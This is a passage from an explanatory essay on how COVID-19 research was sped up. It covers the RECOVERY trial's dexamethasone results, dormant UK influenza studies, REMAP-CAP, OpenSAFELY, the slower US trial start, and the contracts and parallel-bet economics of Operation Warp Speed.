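| Invasive ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen, no invasive ventilator | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
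| Neither | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

After adjustment for age, the drug saved about one life for every eight patients treated on ventilators and about one for every 24 treated on oxygen. Patients who needed neither got no benefit and may have been harmed. Horby and colleagues suggest that the drug calms the immune reaction that damages the lungs late in the illness, which would explain why it didn't help patients at an earlier stage. A trial of 130 patients with the same mix would have had about 20 on ventilators, far too few to show these effects.

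The overall 17 percent reduction in deaths depends on an adjustment for age, which the investigators added only after they noticed that the dexamethasone group was, by chance, 1.1 years older on average. Without the adjustment, the reduction was 11 percent. Age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19, so the adjustment was sensible, but it is better to specify such choices in advance. The result for patients on ventilators hardly depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted difference there is almost four standard errors from zero. A later analysis that combined seven trials of steroids in critically ill patients, including RECOVERY, confirmed the benefit.

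Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated that the drug saved 260 lives in Britain in the month after the announcement, assuming every hospital adopted it at once. That is about 37 lives per 1,000 people admitted, and only about 7,000 were admitted that month. Later waves were much larger, so the eventual total must have been much higher, even though death rates fell.

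By the same estimate, each day of delay led to roughly nine more deaths. If hospitals would have acted on the interim result of 28 May, waiting until 16 June led to at least 165 more deaths in Britain alone. But the wait also gave doctors more reliable evidence about whom to treat. The apparent harm to patients not receiving oxygen had looked statistically significant in May but was uncertain in the final data.

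Knowlson and Torgerson also argue that the trial could have been much faster. It enrolled at most about 15 percent of eligible patients, and individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 percent. They estimate that if hospitals had averaged 50 percent, the trial would have filled up by 1 April, and an answer on 9 April would have saved another 2,880 lives by mid-July. This is too optimistic, because patients who joined on 1 April would not have completed their 28 days of follow-up until 29 April, and many of the people in the calculation had entered hospital by then. Still, low enrolment probably led to far more deaths than the committee's caution did.

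### Objections to the shortcuts

Patients and doctors in RECOVERY knew which drug each patient was getting. This couldn't bias the record of who died, but it could affect the rest of a patient's care. About 8 percent of the usual-care group received a steroid anyway, which would make dexamethasone look slightly less effective than it is. The secondary results are more open to bias. Fewer patients on dexamethasone went on to need a ventilator (6.2 percent against 8.2), but a doctor who believed in the drug might have waited longer before using one. Placebos would have prevented this, but the organisers would have had to prepare a matching one for every drug in the middle of the first wave.

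Critics also objected that the investigators announced the result at a press conference, before any paper was available. "We announced the results at lunchtime, it became policy by tea time," Landray told The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work*. Knowlson and Torgerson defend the early announcement because more than 200 British patients would have died if the team had waited for the journal, which published on 17 July with only trivial changes. But the preprint came out on 22 June, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, and waiting six days for that would have led to about 50 more deaths. Announcing early was still defensible, because the protocol was public and the announcement gave the size of the effect for the patients who benefited.

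That November, a press release from another trial, REMAP-CAP, reported a 99.75 percent probability that the arthritis drug tocilizumab was better than no such treatment, but not how much better. RECOVERY's committee found this unhelpful and kept its own tocilizumab comparison going. The final results, from 4,116 patients, confirmed that the drug saved lives.

The participants did not fully represent hospital patients with COVID-19. *Clinical trial results in context* (Pessoa-Amorim, Goldacre and colleagues, 2024) compared 38,510 of them with 346,271 people admitted with the disease in England. Participants were three years younger on average, and only 15 percent were 80 or older, compared with 28 percent of all patients. After adjustment for age and sex, 23.7 percent of participants and 24.8 percent of all patients died within 28 days. This difference in mortality was wider in the first wave,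 when the dexamethasone patients joined. A drug that cuts deaths by a fixed proportion saves more lives among sicker patients, so the trial may have understated the number of lives that treatment could save at the time. The trial also provides weaker evidence about very old and frail people, who might have responded differently.

The hardest objection to answer is that the trial needed Britain's National Health Service, with its linked records and existing research network. Of the 46,010 people who had joined by September 2022, 97 percent were in the United Kingdom, even though the trial had opened in other countries in early 2021. Simple trials are possible elsewhere. WHO's Solidarity trial enrolled more than 14,000 patients in over 30 countries by January 2021, and CHEST Physician describes a Kenyan-led trial of steroids for pneumonia published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in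 2025. But neither is evidence that a country without such a system could have matched RECOVERY's speed.

### From COVID-19 to influenza and pneumonia

RECOVERY has tested 16 treatments in adults with COVID-19, according to the University of Oxford's *Development Safety Update Report (DSUR)* (2026). Five reduced deaths in at least some patients: dexamethasone, tocilizumab, baricitinib (another arthritis drug), and two antibody treatments. The benefits lasted at least six months. Ten others showed no conclusive benefit or harm, including convalescent plasma, which was tested in a comparison of 11,558 patients. Higher doses of steroids increased deaths among patients who needed oxygen but not ventilatory support. The committee spotted this at a routine review, and the trial stopped giving the higher doses to these patients in May 2022.

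Some of these answers are less reliable than others. The comparison for the antiviral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir closed with 137 patients, barely more than the typical small trial of early 2020, so its failure to find a benefit is very weak evidence that there is none.

RECOVERY now tests treatments for influenza and for pneumonia caught outside hospital. In July 2026, RECOVERY's *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) reported that another trial, REMAP-CAP, had found more deaths among critically ill influenza patients given oseltamivir, a standard antiviral. RECOVERY's committee discussed the finding with REMAP-CAP's board, reviewed the available data and kept critically ill patients in its own oseltamivir comparison. The committee had made a similar decision in 2020, when it kept the hydroxychloroquine arm open.

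Recruitment is now far slower than in the pandemic. The trial has been testing dexamethasone for pneumonia since January 2024 and had recruited 1,930 patients for that comparison by 11 May 2026 (Sandercock, 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report*). Only about 5 percent of these patients die within the trial's follow-up, so detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths to the statistical standard set for COVID-19 would require roughly 25,000 people. Recruiting them at the present rate would take about 30 years. In 2020 the trial could answer the same kind of question in three months, partly because hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients and a quarter of them were dying.

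## Trial protocols and data systems prepared before the pandemic

RECOVERY's investigators enrolled their first patient ten days after the first draft of the protocol, but parts of the trial were much older. The dexamethasone comparison came from a British influenza trial that doctors had designed years earlier and left dormant, and the follow-up relied on records the National Health Service (NHS) already kept. Researchers on several other studies that reported quickly in 2020 had also done much of their work before the pandemic.

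### The dormant influenza studies

The influenza pandemic of 2009 showed how little time researchers have. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that one trial of steroids for critically ill patients began two or three weeks after the peak and recruited 26 of the 438 patients it needed. Several British studies funded in 2009 also finished too late to affect care, but one funded in 2008 was published within weeks of the first British cases.

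In 2012 the National Institute for Health Research, which funds research in the NHS, paid for nine studies for teams to set up, get approved and keep on standby. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes how much upkeep this took. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close studies that had no patients. A study of when family doctors should send patients to hospital had to add a second computer system because doctors were abandoning the software it ran on.

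Only one of the nine, ASAP, was a randomised trial. It was to compare low-dose dexamethasone with a placebo in 2,200 influenza patients. The investigators planned to enrol the first patient within four weeks of activation and the last about six weeks later. Brittain, Meakin and colleagues (2015) reported in *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* that 40 hospitals had approval to take part.

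Lim and colleagues rehearsed the start of the trial at one hospital in 2015, with a junior doctor playing the patient. The dummy drug reached the hospital on day 28 and the "patient" joined on day 30. The exercise cost £1,995 and exposed a serious flaw. The trial's packs came in cartons, arranged in random order so that doctors could take the next one, but the stock system required pharmacists to unpack each carton and log every pack. That could have scrambled the order and spoiled the randomisation.

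In 2018 the funder asked the nine teams to prepare for other new infections too. Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reported in *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* that eight of the nine studies had been adapted and activated for COVID-19. ASAP became the dexamethasone arm of RECOVERY, which was probably better than running it as planned. With about 1,100 patients in each group, ASAP would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference in deaths observed in RECOVERY, or two in three if the true effect was the age-adjusted 17 percent reduction. It would also have needed a placebo, which RECOVERY did not use.

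### A protocol for an unknown disease

In about 2012, the International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC), a network of research groups, worked with WHO on a protocol for describing patients with any dangerous new infection. British researchers activated their version on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

The protocol had three tiers. In the lowest, staff copied information from routine medical records and removed identifying details, which the rules in England and Wales allowed them to do without consent. The higher tiers added blood and other samples, which required consent from patients or their representatives. Doctors could enrol anyone with a "high likelihood of infection", because a test for a new disease might not exist.

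In *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19*, Docherty, Harrison and colleagues (2020) described patients admitted to 208 hospitals by 19 April, about a third of all COVID-19 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales. They found that obesity increased the risk of death, which the Chinese data had not highlighted, and that looking only for cough and fever would miss 7 percent of hospital patients. The government's scientific advisers received regular reports before the paper appeared.

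That paper came out on 22 May, the same day as Surgisphere's paper on hydroxychloroquine. It had taken 2,468 research nurses, administrators and medical students to enrol the British study's 20,133 patients, about eight each. Surgisphere claimed to have data on almost five times as many patients.

Even with so many staff, much of the British data was missing because research nurses were ill or had gone back to treating patients. A third of the patients were still in hospital, so the reported death rate of 26 percent was a minimum. Other countries could use the same protocol. WHO's ethics committee had approved it, but every country and site still needed local approval, according to Baruch, Rojek and colleagues in *Symptom-based case definitions for COVID-19*.

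### REMAP-CAP's pandemic mode

REMAP-CAP is a platform trial for intensive-care patients with severe pneumonia caught outside hospital. It groups treatments into domains, such as steroids or antibiotics, and can randomise the same patient in several domains at once. As results accumulate, a computer assigns more patients to the treatments that seem to be working.

Doctors began designing the REMAP-CAP pneumonia trial after 2009, and by January 2020 it was running in 52 intensive-care units in 13 countries (Angus, Berry and colleagues, *The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study*, 2020). It had recruited only 340 patients by the end of 2019, although Australia's medical research council alone had given it $4.4 million in 2015 (Science in Public, *Which treatments will save lives in ICU?*, 2020). A funder who judged the trial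 only by patient numbers might well have stopped supporting it.

The main protocol of the REMAP-CAP trial included a category, empty in normal years, for patients with a pandemic infection. The steering committee could open it at less than 24 hours' notice, and each hospital would join when the infection reached its area. The trial's *Pandemic Appendix to the Core Protocol* (2020) sets out the detailed rules and says that emergency research must be "pre-planned, pre-approved, and practiced". But the organisers approved the first version of this appendix only on 31 January 2020, eight days after their first meeting about COVID-19. Hospitals could begin under the main protocol's approval while ethics committees considered the appendix.

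New treatments in REMAP-CAP needed their own ethical approval and contracts, and the organisers had added the first ones by mid-March. By mid-May the trial had enrolled 471 COVID-19 patients, while RECOVERY already had many thousands. REMAP-CAP had fewer partly because it was then recruiting in intensive care, where there are far fewer patients.

The trial was still large enough to find a benefit from tocilizumab, which RECOVERY later confirmed. Of the 350 patients given the drug, 98 (28 percent) died, compared with 142 of 397 (36 percent) in the control group, according to *Repurposing of drugs targeting the cytokine storm induced by SARS-CoV-2*.

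### NHS records and OpenSAFELY

The NHS gives each patient a number that appears in records from family doctors, hospitals and laboratories, so researchers can follow people without contacting them again. It also has a network of research staff in ordinary hospitals. RECOVERY and the ISARIC study both used that network, which neither could have built in a few weeks.

One of the dormant studies, EAVE in Scotland, had already linked family doctors' records to virus tests, hospital admissions and deaths. Its team had automated the analysis so that other staff could run it if the researchers fell ill. In spring 2020 the team expanded EAVE to cover much more of the country, and had to wait for new ethical and privacy permissions. Within a year, EAVE had enough linked data to show that a first vaccine dose greatly reduced hospital admissions.

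In the spring of 2020, researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing existing patient records. They built it with a company that already stored family doctors' records for about 40 percent of people in England. Normally, researchers get a copy of the data, which is a serious privacy risk when the records cover millions of people. With OpenSAFELY, they write their analysis code using made-up records in the same format. The system then runs that code on the real records, which stay in the company's data centre, and staff check the summary tables before releasing them.

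OpenSAFELY's first results, posted in early May, covered more than 17 million adults. They showed that Black and South Asian people were more likely to die of COVID-19, and that existing illness and deprivation explained only part of the difference. The study was observational and carried the usual risk of bias. Like Surgisphere, OpenSAFELY did not share its patient records, but readers knew where the data came from, and the team published its code and a log of every analysis.

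### Why the United States started later

On 17 April 2020 ACTIV, an American partnership of government agencies, companies and universities, set up a group to organise treatment trials. The group aimed to launch at least three master protocols within four to five months, each able to test several treatments. RECOVERY had already been enrolling patients for four weeks when the group was set up.

| Study | Starting point | First patients | Time taken |
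|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | First draft, 9 March | 19 March | 10 days |
| ISARIC study in Britain | Activation, 17 January | 6 February | 20 days |
| ASAP rehearsal | Activation, 15 September 2015 | 15 October 2015 | 30 days |
| REMAP-CAP's new COVID-19 treatments | First meeting, 23 January | Mid-March | About 7 weeks |
| ACTIV | Working group, 17 April | August to September (planned) | 4–5 months |

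The starting points differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. ACTIV also had a harder job than RECOVERY in some ways, because it tested many new drugs and included people who were not in hospital. By July 2023 it had studied 37 treatments in more than 25,000 patients. But the delay was a problem for ACTIV-1, one of the first three trials. Its team had planned to add the trial's drugs to standard treatment with remdesivir, an antiviral. By the time the trial opened, RECOVERY had changed standard treatment by showing that dexamethasone worked.

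American researchers could start a trial quickly when they had a network ready. The National Institutes of Health enrolled the first patient in its remdesivir trial on 21 February, almost a month before RECOVERY enrolled its first, and had more than 1,000 within two months. So contracts and ethics review added work but did not prevent a fast trial.

The experience of UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group that became REMAP-CAP's first American site, gives some idea of how much work joining the trial took. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes going through a university ethics board and a central one in parallel. The university board required a doctor to discuss consent with each patient face to face, which the team arranged by video. Programmers also had to connect the trial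 to the electronic records of 20 hospitals. Huang and colleagues advise other hospitals to begin with ordinary trial forms and add such links later. Fragmented records therefore need not delay the first patient, though they make follow-up harder and more expensive. UPMC's managers strongly supported the trial, and hospitals without that support probably found joining harder.

The lack of a central priority list probably did the most damage in the United States. Britain's chief medical officers named three national priority trials, including RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP, and asked hospitals to enrol patients in them. The hospital group UPMC and its university had to set up their own system for prioritising competing studies. US trials of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine planned to enrol enough patients for nearly 17 comparisons of the size RECOVERY planned for each drug, an excess that better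 records or faster contracts would not have prevented.

Earlier investment also mattered. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Europe, Australasia and Canada had led REMAP-CAP's development since 2014, while the United States joined only in 2020. Japan was still joining in 2021.

### Preparations that failed, and plans made for influenza

Only one of the dormant British studies never started. It would have measured how many people had been infected, which the Santa Clara team tried to estimate with volunteers from Facebook. The study was going to collect blood samples through the Health Survey for England, which visits a representative sample of households, but the survey stopped its visits because of social distancing. Simpson and colleagues had noted in 2019 that the study depended on the survey continuing through a pandemic, but no substitute was ready.

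There was also little preparation for testing measures other than drugs and vaccines. None of the nine dormant studies was a trial of such a measure. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* found the British evidence on these measures weak. For 11 kinds of measure, including ventilation and testing people without symptoms, there were only modelling studies.

The official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong disease, and some of the research plans support that conclusion. REMAP-CAP's antiviral domain contained only influenza drugs, so the organisers could not use it for COVID-19. COVID-19 also mostly spared young children, for whom influenza is dangerous.

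Evidence about treatments for other respiratory infections did not reliably apply to COVID-19 either. Observational studies had linked steroids to more deaths from influenza. In REMAP-CAP's comparison of patients with severe pneumonia, about 15 percent of those given the steroid hydrocortisone died, compared with 10 percent of those not given it (*Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*). With only 122 patients in the control group, this is weak evidence of harm, but no reason to expect a benefit. A planner choosing COVID-19 treatments from such results could easily have left out the steroid dexamethasone.

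The influenza plans still helped research more than they harmed it, because much of their content was not specific to influenza. A study of pregnant women needed only the name of the infection changed. *Building Local Research Capacity for Global Pandemic Preparedness* reports that WHO adapted existing protocols, including ones for influenza antibody surveys, into a standard set of COVID-19 studies. Even ASAP was useful, because its organisers treated the value of steroids as an open question.

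### What to settle in advance

A protocol written before an emergency has to leave open which disease and treatments it will cover. REMAP-CAP keeps each group of treatments in a separate appendix, so the organisers can add or remove a group without rewriting the rest. Consent and the flow of data depend much less on the disease, so the ISARIC study's protocol could specify years ahead which information needed a patient's agreement, what staff would record and where they would send it.

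A trial's main outcome is harder to settle completely in advance. Death is a safe choice of outcome if enough patients are likely to die, but researchers may not know that at the start. Two drugs in ACTIV-1 failed on the trial's main outcome, time to recovery, but seemed to reduce deaths. REMAP-CAP's pandemic rules compromise by setting a default outcome, the number of days a patient is alive and out of intensive care in the first three weeks, and listing some alternatives. The steering committee has to choose an outcome before the first analysis of pandemic patients and publish its choice.

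Someone also needs the authority to start a prepared study. ASAP's organisers planned to activate it when a pandemic was declared (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013, *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu*). WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, 54 days after British researchers had activated the ISARIC study. REMAP-CAP's steering committee could take a WHO declaration into account but did not have to wait for one. This rule is better because a late start can ruin the whole study, as it did the steroid trial of 2009, while a false alarm wastes only some staff time.

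## Operation Warp Speed and paying for work in parallel

Researchers who had prepared their trials before 2020 could start quickly, but nobody could have a finished vaccine waiting for an unknown virus. The US government saved time on vaccines by paying companies to carry out several steps at once instead of one after another, as they normally would. It announced this programme, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May 2020 and aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Americans began receiving doses on 14 December 2020.

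### The steps that overlapped

A company developing a vaccine normally starts with laboratory and animal studies, then tests the vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in fewer than 100 volunteers. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred people and looks for side effects and early signs that the vaccine works. Phase 3 involves thousands and measures how well it prevents illness. The company then applies for a licence and expands its manufacturing. Each phase costs more than the one before, so companies prefer to see the results of one phase before paying for the next.

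GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how six vaccine companies saved time. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. At least three of the six began human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on results from other vaccines made with the same technology. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing during the trials.

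Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive and the programme's chief scientific adviser, said his team had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't" (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*). All six companies still tested their vaccines on a small group before giving them to thousands of people, and none skipped the large efficacy trial.

A phase 3 vaccine trial can finish only when enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. By the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Because the trial was so large and the epidemic so severe, those 170 cases accumulated in less than four months.

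The FDA did accept a shorter follow-up. It authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use after a median of about two months, whereas a full licence application usually includes at least six. Most side effects appear within six weeks, so the risk was fairly small. In April 2021 officials paused use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe blood clot among about 7 million recipients. A longer trial would hardly have helped, because at that rate a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would have had about a 2 percent chance of including even one case.

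Another shortcut may have had a bigger downside. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that was likely to work and accepted that it might be higher than necessary. If half the dose would have worked as well, the same factories could have vaccinated people twice as fast.

### Six contracts

Operation Warp Speed originally planned for eight vaccines, two on each of four technologies, according to an article by Slaoui and a colleague quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. It ended up with six vaccines on three technologies. All six train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making the protein, viral-vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself.

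The table shows each vaccine's first production contract, as listed in GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), and what happened afterwards. Each contract was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Technology | Contract | When the government paid | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | Authorisation on 11 December 2020 |
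| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | At milestones along the way | Authorisation on 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | August 2020, $1 billion | At milestones | Authorisation on 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020, $1.2 billion | At milestones | No authorisation, though many other countries used it |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | At milestones | Authorisation in July 2022 |
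| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | At milestones | No authorisation |

The government also paid for much of the development work. Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and related work. In a later production contract, the government agreed to pay $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. Moderna met that deadline, so it qualified for another $300 million on the first 100 million doses. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to the programme.

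Economists distinguish "push" funding, which covers a company's costs whether or not it succeeds, from "pull" funding, which rewards success. Pfizer's contract provided only pull funding, yet its vaccine was the first to be ready. This is evidence against crediting Warp Speed's early payments with the whole achievement. Pfizer was large enough to afford to build factories at its own risk, and it had a guaranteed buyer.

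Moderna was much smaller and had never brought a product to market, and officials told GAO that the interim payments helped its cash flow. The government expected 487 million doses by the end of May 2021. Because Janssen's vaccine needed only one dose, that was enough for 287 million people, including 187 million supplied by Moderna and Janssen. Push funding may therefore have done little to bring forward the first dose, but it probably increased the later supply a great deal.

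### The arithmetic of parallel bets

Suppose that six vaccines each have a 30 percent chance of success and that their results are independent. The chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 88 percent. Now suppose that three of the vaccines use one technology and three use another, and that vaccines sharing a technology succeed or fail together. The government is then making only two independent bets, so the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

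Real vaccines fall somewhere in between. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, assumed that a vaccine could fail at any of four levels. Its chance of success is

$$q_o \times q_p \times q_s \times q_j$$

where $q_o$ is the chance that any vaccine against the virus can work, $q_p$ the chance that the technology works, $q_s$ the chance that the particular version of the technology works, and $q_j$ the chance that nothing goes wrong with the individual product. Success includes manufacturing the vaccine on a large scale. In August 2020 they set $q_o$ at 0.9, $q_s$ at 0.8 and $q_j$ at 0.5 for a vaccine already in phase 3. They set $q_p$ at 0.8 for most technologies but only 0.6 for mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had ever used.

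These numbers give a rough estimate for a programme like Warp Speed, with two vaccines on each of three technologies. If all six reach phase 3, and each pair uses the same version of its technology, the chance that at least one product in a pair avoids a problem of its own is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The mRNA pair then has a 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36 chance of producing a success, and each of the other pairs 0.48, provided that a vaccine is possible at all. The overall chance is

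$$0.9 \times \left[1 - (1-0.36)(1-0.48)^2\right] \approx 0.74$$

Six viral-vector vaccines of the same kind would have had only a 57 percent chance of including at least one that worked. No portfolio could do better than 90 percent, because the model includes a 10 percent chance that every vaccine fails.

The two mRNA vaccines finished first. Ahuja and colleagues wrote that this might have been luck, or that they might have been too pessimistic. Either way, a planner who backed only proven technologies would have backed neither vaccine.

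Vaccines can also fail together if they share a factory. Emergent BioSolutions was making the active ingredient of both viral-vector vaccines for the US market. In early 2021, workers at its Baltimore plant mixed up ingredients of the two and ruined up to 15 million doses of the Janssen vaccine.

### An unused factory and a month of delay

A company has little reason to build a factory before it knows that its vaccine works, and little reason to build a large one. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) points out that a company selling a billion courses (a course is all the doses one person needs) at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year, but delivering them in a month takes twelve times the capacity. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues,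 2021) estimated that the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to the world, when companies were charging between $6 and $40 a course.

Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a vaccine factory costs about $10 for each course it can make in a year. Vaccinating 250 million people in three months takes an annual capacity of a billion courses, so the factory would cost about $10 billion. They estimated that building it before authorisation would let the United States finish vaccinating in July 2021 instead of October, and that finishing three months earlier would be worth $390 billion, or $130 billion a month. By these figures, building a factory that never makes a usable dose would lose as much as delaying vaccination by a little over two days.

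If the vaccine succeeds, the government would have needed the factory anyway, so building early wastes money only when the vaccine fails. Early building therefore pays when

$$p \, G > (1-p) \, C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ the value of the time saved and $C$ the cost of the factory. With $G$ at $390 billion and $C$ at $10 billion, the government should build for any vaccine with more than a 2.5 percent chance. The choice between acting and waiting on an unproven drug had the same structure, except that a mistake there killed patients. The mistake here costs only money, and the government knows beforehand how much.

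Each additional factory is worth less, because its vaccine may only duplicate another's success. Athey and colleagues list the order in which a government should add vaccine candidates to maximize the chance that at least one succeeds. The sixth raises that chance by 3.7 percentage points, worth about $14 billion, and the seventh by 2.5 points, worth just under $10 billion. By this simple calculation, the government should stop at about six, the number it chose.

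Ahuja and colleagues recommended 27 candidates for the United States, at a cost of about $55 billion. Their model spreads the money over smaller factories and counts the benefit of a second or third successful vaccine, since more supply means faster vaccination. But half that budget would have produced 84 percent of the benefit. The first half returns about nine dollars per dollar spent and the second half less than two, so the case for building factories early is much stronger than the case for 27 candidates.

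All these estimates depend on supply being the bottleneck. By 27 March 2021, the government had distributed about 181 million doses, but health workers had reported giving only 148 million. More factories would not have helped much where clinics could not keep up, or later, when many unvaccinated people did not want the vaccine.

### What the programme inherited

The first authorisation came seven months after the programme's launch, but it built on years of earlier work. Scientists studying the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had identified the spike protein as a good target and learned how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health were already developing a MERS vaccine together. They settled on a COVID-19 design within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

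Operation Warp Speed relied on earlier work that money spent in 2020 could not have bought in time. In 2013, the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. Janssen used the same viral vector as in its Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi used the same method as in one of its influenza vaccines. The trials also recruited many volunteers through clinics and networks built for HIV research.

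### Uranium and penicillin

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat trace this approach to the Second World War. In June 1940, President Roosevelt set up the body that became the Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. It grew from eight people to 1,500 and paid universities and companies to solve military problems.

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind that an atomic bomb needs, and at first nobody knew which method of separating it would work on an industrial scale. The government paid for several in case some failed, and also for reactors to make plutonium, another bomb material. By 1945 engineers were passing uranium through three separation methods in turn, because each worked best at a different stage.

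For penicillin, only one of two parallel approaches worked in time for the war. The government funded a large effort to make the drug chemically and a separate one to grow it in bulk from mould. Penicillin grown from mould supplied the wartime armies, while chemists did not work out a practical synthesis until 1957. The money spent on synthesis added nothing to wartime supply, but nobody could have been sure of that at the start.

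Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that ordinary economics is a poor guide in a crisis. Economists usually ask how much research a market will neglect, and they treat duplicated effort as waste. In a crisis, spending too little on research usually does far more harm than spending too much, so duplication can be sensible insurance. Gross and Sampat also treat production and delivery as part of the research problem, since an invention can't end a crisis if nobody can make or use it. They list as an open question whether any crisis programmes have failed. Until someone answers it, survivorship bias may make the atomic bomb and penicillin look more typical than they were.

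### Secrecy, distribution and access

Outsiders could not easily judge whether the government had made good deals. Ahuja and colleagues noted in February 2021 that the full contracts were not public. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through flexible agreements exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

The contracts also gave the government limited control. In five of the six, the government could have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company gave up or went bankrupt, but not just because production was going badly or the government wanted more doses. Pfizer's contract had no such clause, and Pfizer did not have to let officials into its factories.

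Slaoui had promised "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which was about ten times too high, according to BioCentury. Companies had released only 64 million doses by the end of January. But the total reached 226 million by 29 March, so the programme was a few months late but did not fail.

Operation Warp Speed was good at shipping vaccines to the states but much weaker at helping local clinics plan. The Institute for Progress' *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* praises officials for rehearsing shipments repeatedly and developing special packaging while the trials were still running. But GAO recommended in September 2020 that the health department set a timetable for a national plan covering distribution and vaccination, and found that states often did not know how many doses they would get or when.

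Rich countries also bought far more than they needed. By April 2021 the United States had contracts for 1.2 billion doses, enough for about 650 million people, though it had only about 265 million adults. This was reasonable insurance while most of the vaccines were unproven, but it put American orders ahead of other countries'. Athey and colleagues report that by June 2022 only 13 percent of people in low-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination. They argue that governments should pay for factory capacity rather than for a set number of doses, because a factory can serve other countries once it has supplied the first buyer. That works less well if glass vials or raw materials are scarce, since governments would then compete for those instead.

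Treatments got much less attention than vaccines. Warp Speed's original remit included them, but it later focused on vaccines and spun off treatments and diagnostic tests, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, write that the programme was explicitly modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that the pandemic posed dozens of other problems that might have benefited from a coordinated effort. Bush's office had worked on many urgent problems at once, including radar and malaria as well as the bomb. Putting vaccines first was sensible, but trials of existing drugs were much cheaper and could save lives in the months before any vaccine was ready.

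### Attempts to repeat it

Warp Speed quickly became a model for other causes. American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* presents it as a general guide to industrial policy, and others have called for similar programmes in fields as different as clean energy and AI safety. D'Souza and colleagues ask more carefully which of its features would work elsewhere, and for which needs.

The closest attempt to repeat Operation Warp Speed was Project NextGen, which the US health department launched in 2023 with about $5 billion. Its goal was to produce COVID-19 vaccines that protect for longer, block infection better or work against new variants. The department again funded several technologies and paid for trials, but none of the vaccines it backed had reached the market by August 2025. That month, it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

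Conditions were much less favourable than in 2020. Most people already had some immunity and good vaccines were on the market, so a new vaccine had to beat an existing one in trials where severe cases were rare. Far fewer people wanted another dose, so a guaranteed purchase was harder to justify. Political support had also faded, especially for mRNA vaccines. The government could still pay for work in parallel, but each month saved was worth much less than the $130 billion that had justified building factories for unproven vaccines.

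## Living reviews and rapid peer review of preprints

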